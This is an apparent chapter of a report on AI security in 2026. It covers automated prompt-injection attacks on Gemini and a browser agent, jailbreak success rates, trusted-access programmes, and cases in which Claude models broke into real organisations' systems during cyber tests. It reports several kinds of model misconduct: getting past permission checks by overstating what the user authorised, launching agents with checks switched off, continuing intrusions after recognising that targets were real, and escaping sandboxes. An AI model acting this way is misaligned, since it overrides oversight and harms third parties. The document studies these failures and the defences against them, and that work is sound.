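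The last protection is a record of each tool call. TechRepublic recommends logging the call, the authorisation decision and the resources involved. For Maya, a useful entry would show that the assistant declined four meetings, that she had asked only for a summary, and that the assistant had just read an outsider's invitation. An investigator could then tell an injection from a misunderstanding and restore the meetings. The drawback is that somebody has to store and protect a detailed history of what Maya opened and did.

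The application should record what authority each action had, because the model's account may be wrong. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 had occasionally bypassed safety classifiers or permission checks while employees were using it, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it launched other agents with permission checks switched off. These cases together made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Each time, the model was trying to finish the user's task, and no outsider had planted an instruction.

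### Google's automated attackers

Vendors also try to make the model itself harder to fool. Google's researchers found their first successful injections against Gemini by hand, but new versions of the model came out too quickly to keep testing that way, so the researchers built programs that search for injections automatically.

In one set of tests, Gemini had a conversation that contained a private detail, such as a passport number, and then fetched an email or calendar event with a prompt injection in it. An attack counted as successful only if Gemini made a working tool call that sent the detail to the attacker. The researchers tested each injection on conversations that the attacking program had not been given, since a real attacker would not know what the victim had discussed.

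In every scenario, at least one program found an injection that worked against an undefended Gemini 2.0 in over 70% of cases. A highly successful injection cost less than $10 to create. The researchers used the successful injections to generate thousands more, paired them with responses that carried out the user's original request, and trained Gemini 2.5 on the pairs. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so that they could test whether its effects carried over to a tool it had left out. The table shows how often the best injection from each program obtained a passport number.

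| Attacking program | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the model's responses | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Revises its wording using a second model's criticism | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Adds random text | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues summarise this as an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the average fall in percentage points across the six pairs. As with jailbreaks, the best attack matters more than the average. On the calendar, the best attack still worked 94.6% of the time and needed only an ordinary outsider's access.

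Testing with old attacks would have hidden this. When Shi and colleagues replayed injections written for Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%, even though the test used tools not included in the training. They suspect that the newer model's greater ability partly offset the training. They found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, presumably because they also follow the attacker's instructions better.

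Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 reduced the calendar figure from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, the figure for the older model, which had not been retrained, was 10.8%, so most of the protection in this case came from the warning rather than retraining. All these tests excluded the other safeguards that Google puts around Gemini.

### OpenAI's browser agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a more elaborate attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded for injections that made the browser agent carry out harmful tasks. Before using an attack, the model could test it in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise. OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker had an advantage over outside attackers.

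Some of the resulting attacks steered the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that OpenAI had not seen in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and gave it to all Atlas users. It also used the records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context. This is a form of rapid response in which the company creates the attacks itself, so it can begin repairs before criminals find the same weakness. But OpenAI published no attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helped.

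OpenAI also advised users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need for a task, and to avoid requests as broad as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". Users who follow this advice lose some of the convenience that makes a browser agent attractive. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully solved. Brave, a rival browser maker, had also warned that all AI-powered browsers were vulnerable, according to Fortune.

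### Prompt injection results in 2026

In these tests, an attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded against the same model. If each attempt on the screen-based system without safeguards had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so the attacks must have worked easily in some situations and hardly ever in others.

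Later Claude models did much better. The Decoder reported that on a general injection test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported no successful attacks against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That is a strong result, but if the scenarios were independent, a true attack success rate of 2% would still produce it about 7% of the time. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark.

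OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October figures for the related GPT-6 Sol were 99.99% robustness to direct attacks and 97.13% to instructions hidden in outside material. If the second figure means that 2.87% of hidden instructions worked, and attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in about 24 attempts.

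None of this supports a ranking of companies. A mid-2026 comparison by VentureBeat found that Anthropic published injection results for four kinds of use, while OpenAI published a single score for one kind, based on known attacks. Google published none for its Gemini 3 models. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, uses longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A security vendor has an interest in finding such attacks, but the result is still a reason not to treat a near-zero score on one test as immunity.

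### The July 2026 disclosures

In July 2026, two companies disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems without any attacker's help. OpenAI reported on 21 July that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

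In each run, the model had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised each time that the system was real, but continued |
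| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's infrastructure | Considered that the internet might be real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

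The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic found it mildly encouraging that the newest model was the one that stopped, but acknowledged that the three incidents involved different tasks and so were not a controlled comparison.

These were failures of testing, not misuse by customers. Nobody asked the models to attack a real company, and Anthropic had switched off its usual classifiers and monitoring to measure what the models could do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about whether a criminal could get the same help from a public Claude model. They are much better evidence about isolation, because the test environment was almost the only barrier between the models and other people's computers.

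Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave more weight to the models' behaviour, citing motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, as well as poor operational security. A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute supports that revision. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection cannot explain those actions.

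### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. While it added more layers, it paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models by outside parties, and briefly paused its own. A new classifier monitors for a model aggressively probing its environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly getting internet access. If the classifier detects this, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to more strongly isolated environments, and began using unreleased models to look for weaknesses in that isolation.

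Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to similar practices. Their test environments should have no internet access by default, and they should verify this before every evaluation. They should also check that the task can be solved, because an agent whose target is offline tends to look for another way to finish. Prompts should state which targets and actions are allowed, and should phrase limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if someone has left a connection open. In that case, "You do not have internet access" would be false and might mislead the model. A monitor that knows the permitted scope should watch the run and stop it if the model goes beyond that scope.

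Anthropic suspects that flawed training also contributed. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly. Anthropic had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for review at the end of August. OpenAI also paused a large training run and restarted it on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

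Problems continued on a smaller scale. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files beyond it, which Anthropic rated as low severity. In November, the company reported that Mythos 5.2 was less inclined to escape in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Outside test environments, approved partners were also using Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, and at the end of August Anthropic was still writing the equivalent rules for them.

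## 2026: who gets access to which capabilities

A security tester and a criminal can send a model identically worded requests. Anthropic, describing the cyber safeguards on Fable 5, says the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Users can claim any identity or authorisation in a prompt, and the model has no way to check.

Biology has the same problem. Anthropic gives the example of the blood-pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. It warns that sophisticated attackers use this ambiguity to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

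During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI increasingly dealt with this by collecting evidence about the user and applying different safeguards to different people.

### Four classes of cybersecurity use

When Anthropic restored Fable 5 after suspending it in June, it published the classes that its cyber classifiers are trained to distinguish.

| Class | Example | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
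| Prohibited | Creating ransomware | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Installing security updates | Allow, although the classifiers still block some requests |

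Defenders regularly practise some of the things on the prohibited list, such as hiding from security software and moving data out of a network, to see whether anyone notices. Anthropic still blocks requests for help with these because it thinks attackers would gain far more from that help than defenders would.

Anthropic classes a search for software vulnerabilities as low-risk dual use if other widely available models or tools could find the flaw, and as high-risk dual use if only Fable could. This rule makes sense, since blocking Fable achieves little when an attacker can use something else. But it is hard to apply, because nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone has found it. The boundary also moves whenever a competitor releases a better model.

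Anthropic relaxed the rule in September. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of the new model could search for vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. Penetration testing and searches of compiled programs, whose source code is not available, also remained restricted.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model. Anybody can use Fable, but Anthropic offers Mythos, which has looser safeguards for cybersecurity or the life sciences, only to people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic sold the next version in the same way in November.

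When Fable's safeguards intervene, they usually pass the request to a weaker model. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 4.8 completed the blocked cybersecurity tasks and Claude Opus 5 completed the blocked biology tasks. The protection depends on how much less capable the weaker model is and on that model's own safeguards.

Benchmark scores roughly indicate how much the restrictions reduce performance for ordinary users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agentic coding, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The gap was much smaller on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, where Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes this smaller gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. These averages obscure large differences between users, since a virologist may see a fallback on almost every question and a programmer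 may never see one.

Fallback also complicates research, because two models may have contributed to one result. IntuitionLabs' *claude fable 5.1 · claude mythos 5.1* advises scientists to record the exact model and every fallback, and to repeat important analyses.

Selling one model in two forms also creates security risks. Fable has all of Mythos's abilities, so anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards could use the restricted ones. An attacker who takes over a Mythos account doesn't need a jailbreak for the tasks that account is allowed to perform.

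OpenAI also loosens the safeguards around its general models, but it trains separate models for the most sensitive security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows why the company considered separate models necessary. OpenAI measured how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% after OpenAI removed the system-level filters for vetted defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

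Nearly all the resistance to these requests therefore came from the model's own refusal training. But OpenAI chose requests at the dangerous end of security work. Removing the filters could help a defender much more with a milder request that the model itself would answer.

A provider can also build a restricted model into a product, so that customers benefit from its ability to find software flaws but can't give it arbitrary instructions. Anthropic did this in August with Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests repairs for a person to review. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced that partners' security tools would soon use the model.

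### What users have to prove

Trusted access gives developers some of the evidence that a prompt lacks. For its Cyber Verification Program (CVP), Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. Companies provide their legal name, address and registration number, and describe the work they want to do. These checks also make it harder for a banned user to return under another name, but they cannot establish what a user intends.

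Organisations that want to run simulated attacks must show that they really do this work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* accepts several kinds of evidence from a testing firm, including a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and has done recent work for a client. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance.

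Many of the remaining requirements are meant to stop thieves from using an approved account. Organisations on the CVP's basic tier must replace their API keys at least every seven days. If a thief copies a key at a random moment, it will work for three and a half days on average, whereas a permanent key works until somebody notices the theft. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys on this tier and require login methods that a fake website cannot capture.

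OpenAI requires individual members of its programme to use a physical security key, and disables password logins on their accounts. Organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber through the API must also send requests from an approved internet address, so a stolen API key is not enough to gain access. Neither measure helps if an attacker controls a computer inside the approved organisation. The provider then has to notice unusual activity, which is one reason both companies monitor trusted users.

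Usage limits restrict the damage if all of this fails. Anthropic caps how many people in an organisation can use its two higher tiers. If a customer exceeds the cap in Anthropic's console, all its workspaces lose access until it complies. By default, companies may use the CVP only for their own security. A firm that wants to serve clients needs separate approval for each service, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let outsiders prompt the model directly.

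### From Project Glasswing to the current programmes

In April 2026, Anthropic initially gave roughly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this limited release with OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which offered more users different capabilities depending on how thoroughly OpenAI had verified them.

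Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The new members included power, water and healthcare companies, and the Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The number of flaws is good evidence that defenders can use the model productively, but it doesn't measure how many of them a public model would have found or how many the partners had repaired.

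In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into the CVP. Until then, the CVP had offered a single level of access to less capable models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Glasswing's members moved to the highest tier automatically, according to the South Korean news report *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지* (정, 2026).

OpenAI reorganised its programme as Daybreak in August, with a Blue tier for defence and a Red tier for simulated attacks. The table shows both companies' programmes at the start of December.

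| Programme | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | What stays blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVP Defense Access | Organisations and individuals who do security work | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a vulnerability is real | Simulated attacks and exploit development |
| CVP Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Tests of the most critical infrastructure and the highest-severity techniques |
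| CVP Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users, reviewed with the US government | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Mass destruction of data, extortion, physical damage |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life-science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models for professional biology research | Everything covered by the models' other safeguards |
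| Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some general models | Reduced safeguards on the newest models, and all specialised cyber models |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations only, with rare exceptions | Fewer refusals on the newest models, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber without further approval, and any unauthorised testing |

The bans listed for Specialized Access apply to all three CVP tiers. They are narrower than the prohibited class on Fable, which includes building tools attackers use to control a compromised machine. Red Team Access covers "offensive tool development", so it probably permits some work that Anthropic blocks for every Fable user.

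By December, the contrast that Axios drew in April had partly reversed. Independent researchers can apply to use Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model for security, with safeguards suited to defensive work. They can also join Daybreak Blue, but OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for Blue members. In effect, Anthropic gives its lowest tier the newest model and limits the tasks, while OpenAI limits both the model and the tasks. It is hard to say which approach is safer because neither company has published how often verified users misuse their access.

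The Life Sciences Verification Program developed more slowly. Fable 5 launched in June with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic narrowed those restrictions in August, but the model still fell back to Opus 5 for virology, toxicology and molecular design, which made it unsuitable for professional drug development. By September, Anthropic had enrolled the programme's first participants in partnership with the US government, and it later opened the programme to applications. Users need separate approval for security and biology work. OpenAI says its separate biology programme also requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the applicant's institution.

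### Copying a model through fake accounts

Restricting access to a model is less useful if someone can copy its abilities into another one. In distillation, a developer sends a model a very large number of questions and trains a second model to imitate the answers. Developers do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic treats unauthorised distillation as a safety risk because whoever copies the model can release the new one without adequate safeguards.

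The classifiers that block dangerous requests are poorly suited to stopping people from copying a model by training on its answers, since most of the questions can be harmless. Copiers also spread the questions over thousands of fake accounts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a copier wants 10 million answers within a month and opens 5,000 accounts. Each account needs about 67 answers a day, which a busy programmer could easily request. If the provider bans 500 of the accounts, the rest can make up the loss by requesting 74 a day each. The provider has to find what the accounts have in common or make each answer less useful for training.

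Anthropic did the latter with Fable 5.1. The model's reasoning is especially valuable to someone trying to copy the model because it shows the steps that led to an answer. Users could extract this reasoning with a publicly documented technique that involved editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's thinking. Anthropic stopped new API accounts from making such edits on 1 September. Existing accounts could continue until later model releases, because an immediate change would have disrupted some customers' software.

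During the delay, a copier could keep using accounts opened before the change. Even after the change reaches everyone, a copier can train on final answers. Anthropic has not published figures on how much the measure reduced copying.

The same group may copy several companies' models, so providers could find linked accounts more easily if they shared what they knew. A US national security memorandum made protection against distillation a government concern as well. It ordered a partnership by October for AI companies and security agencies to share threat intelligence, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reports.

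### Who is left out

Trusted access favours people who can document their work. In May, the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) described a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours. The newsletter's author thought the block was right, and concluded from early cases that Anthropic looked for public work tied to a specific organisation, such as published research or conference talks. A student or someone who works under a pseudonym may have nothing comparable to show.

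Access can depend as much on how someone reaches the model as on who they are. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, someone using Claude for defensive work through the Cursor code editor asked how to join the CVP and learned that only enterprise teams could.

Anthropic has responded to such complaints largely through the October expansion. Individuals can now apply on any paid plan, the company aims to decide within two days, and rejected applicants can try again after a week. These changes address much of the objection for defensive work, but they don't help independent penetration testers, because the tiers that permit simulated attacks accept only organisations.

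Two days is also a long time during an attack. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, incident responders could not use frontier models, according to a security architect quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. He thought Daybreak Blue would fix this, but organisations have to apply before they need it.

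Foreign partners have had less reliable access than American ones. DIGIT reported that after the June suspension, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations first, while international members of Glasswing waited. Mythos 5.1 was also available only to US organisations at its release in September, though Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to include other countries as quickly as possible. A hospital or power company abroad may run the same vulnerable software as an American one, so delaying its access leaves it exposed for longer. Its defences can also depend on decisions by a government it has no influence over.

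### Whether vetting works, and who decides

A criminal group could deceive a reviewer by buying an established company, forging documents or recruiting an employee of a real testing firm. The CVP also relies on the organisation's own statement that it meets several of the requirements, including background checks and network controls. Faking a one-year-old company with two certified testers is expensive for someone planning a petty fraud, but perhaps not for a state.

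As well as vetting users, providers can monitor those they approve, limit their numbers and withdraw access. Anthropic requires members to let it retain data by default, although some organisations are exempt. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for models without the usual filters. But monitoring alone cannot confirm that a customer has permission to test a system, so the provider still has to trust what the customer says.

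OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards can cause harm through misalignment as well as misuse. Even if a user is honest, vetting them does not ensure that the model will stay within their instructions.

A further objection is that private companies decide who counts as a legitimate defender. Anthropic may "review, narrow, or withdraw" access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI considers, among other things, an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community, which leaves it a lot of room for judgement. Both companies can defend some discretion, since publishing exact criteria would help impostors meet them. But a company that competes with some of its applicants has a conflict of interest, and neither programme's published rules provide an independent body to which rejected applicants can appeal.

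### The restrictions users could not see

That conflict of interest became a public dispute in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. In the model's 319-page system card, the company disclosed that it would limit Claude's usefulness for developing frontier language models, including designing specialised AI chips and building the systems that train large models. Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and the company argued that technical enforcement would avoid helping those most willing to break the rules. It also worried that recent models could accelerate their own development.

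Anthropic intended to hide this restriction, unlike those on cybersecurity, biology and copying. It would make Fable's answers less effective rather than have Fable refuse or switch to another model. To do this, Anthropic could change the prompt before it reached the model, add a pattern of numbers to the model's activations to steer its behaviour, or apply a small set of additional trained weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

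In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, software developer Willison (2026) objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced hidden interventions of this kind, and found the justification far-fetched.

Secrecy does make the restriction harder to evade, because an attacker who sees a refusal can rephrase the request until it works, whereas one who receives slightly worse answers may not notice. But a legitimate user caught by mistake may not notice either. That person cannot report a false positive, ask for trusted access or switch to another model, and may spend days looking for an error in their own work. Outsiders who tested Fable on AI research also could not have told whether a poor result reflected the model's ability or Anthropic's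 interference.

The low estimate of affected traffic was only a partial defence, because anyone working on related problems had reason to doubt an answer, even if the restriction had never affected them. Anthropic abandoned the policy after widespread outrage among researchers, as Willison noted in an update to the post.

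## June to August 2026: the recall of Claude Fable 5 and the grading of jailbreaks

Two disputes followed the release of Fable 5. The first was about Anthropic's hidden limits on AI research. The second, between Anthropic and the US government, was about how serious a single jailbreak was, and it left every user without the model for nearly three weeks. The industry then had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was.

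### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. On the same day, it gave a small number of Project Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and the government learned of their report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

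On Friday 12 June, the government applied export controls to both models, barring foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using them. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before.

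On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Export controls were a poor fit for the problem because a jailbreak works equally well for users of any nationality. Even if Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, the order would have left the technique available to American users.

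### What the government is known to have wanted

Officials gave few reasons in public. According to CNAS, the administration described the problem as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS also mentions reports that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken the model, and says the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic said at the time that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. If so, it would have struggled to fix the jailbreak that quickly.

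The White House may also have wanted much more than one repair. Park (2026), in *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No*, relays a Wired report that officials told Anthropic to make the model impossible to jailbreak. Park writes as though Fable had not yet been released, so this second-hand account may contain other errors.

No developer could meet such a demand. Anthropic had said at launch that making a model fully robust was probably impossible. In June, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt, according to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. A government deciding whether to withdraw a model also needs to know how long an attacker would take to find a successful prompt and how much harm it would allow, which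 the proof does not establish.

### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic spent the two weeks after the order reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the vulnerabilities in the report. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work and none of the cyber capabilities that distinguish Mythos from other models.

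If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But confirming a known flaw is easier than finding it, and Anthropic does not say how much it told the weaker models about where to look. The comparison also covers only the vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers found. Someone else using the same technique on different software might have found flaws that only Fable could detect. Anthropic denies that the technique made this possible, though it had an interest in getting its product back on sale.

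Outside commentators mostly avoided siding with either Anthropic or the government. CNAS wrote on 26 June, before Anthropic published its comparison, that the severity was contested because there was no settled process for assessing it. Resilient Cyber accepted Anthropic's finding but also thought the government's concern was straightforward, since a model that can be manipulated into offensive hacking is a national security risk.

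The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of how dangerous this jailbreak was. Officials may still have been reasonable to worry on 12 June, when the model had been out for three days and nobody had published a comparison with weaker models. Their decision to cut off the public is harder to defend. It is the most drastic response CNAS lists, and the milder ones include patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly and limiting access to users with verified identities.

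### How a safety margin absorbs a weak jailbreak

Anthropic's defence also depended on which requests the jailbreak had unlocked. Before launch, Anthropic had given Fable 5's cyber classifiers a much larger safety margin than those of any earlier model. A jailbreak that gets through only a small part of that margin may therefore unlock only harmless requests.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. A classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 for how harmful it looks. The provider blocks requests that score 0.5 or above without a safety margin, and 0.2 or above with one.

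| Request | No jailbreak | Minor jailbreak | Narrow harmful jailbreak | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check code for common mistakes | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Search for an unknown vulnerability | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Write ransomware | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

With the margin, the minor jailbreak unlocks only the code check. Without it, the same jailbreak would also unlock the vulnerability search, whose score has fallen below 0.5. The narrow harmful jailbreak disguises one dangerous request very well but doesn't disguise the others. Anthropic usually rates such jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity because attackers can do little with them. The universal jailbreak gets every request through, even with a margin of this size.

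In the first column, the margin blocks an ordinary programmer who wants a code check and would otherwise get through, even though no attacker is involved.

Anthropic said on 30 June that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far was minor and that nobody had found a universal one. Most of what Amazon reported was minor, but the exploit code is harder to classify. Anthropic's definition of a minor jailbreak includes those that sometimes reach ambiguous behaviour, and a short demonstration that a flaw is real is less useful to a criminal than a finished attack tool. Even so, the classifiers had let through something close to what Anthropic had built them to stop. When Anthropic published its classes of cyber use a few days later, it listed exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable was meant to block, and its exception for vulnerabilities that other models can find does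 not cover exploits.

### The repair

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier for the behaviour in Amazon's report. It stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says that when the technique gets through, any information the model gives is too vague to help an attacker.

The 99% figure is for one known technique. Shen and colleagues' jailbreaks from 2023 became more successful when the researchers changed a few words, so a high score against the original wording is weak evidence about reworded versions. Resilient Cyber writes that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) verified the figure. Anthropic claims only that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. If Anthropic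 reports CAISI's view accurately, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had prompted the recall.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but didn't say how many more, so outsiders cannot weigh the false alarms against the classifier's benefit. The Resilient Cyber article gives a first-hand account of using Fable to look for research papers on jailbreaks, which triggered the model's safeguards and caused a switch to Opus 4.8.

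That fallback makes the repair look less useful. Requests that the new classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Opus's own safeguards may block these requests, but if Anthropic's comparison is correct, the repair mainly changed which model does this kind of work. It may have mattered more as a condition for ending the recall than as protection against attackers.

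### The draft severity scale

Anthropic blamed the crisis partly on the lack of a common way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. Developers had no standard for deciding which reports to handle first, and governments had none for deciding when to step in. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale is based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

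The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a provisional level. CNAS had proposed its own four axes a few days earlier, and the table matches the two sets where they overlap.

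| CJS axis | Scores high if | Scores low if | Nearest CNAS axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output significantly speeds up experts | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | Unlocks |
| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability | Universality |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | Diffusion, in part |
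| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work | Diffusion |

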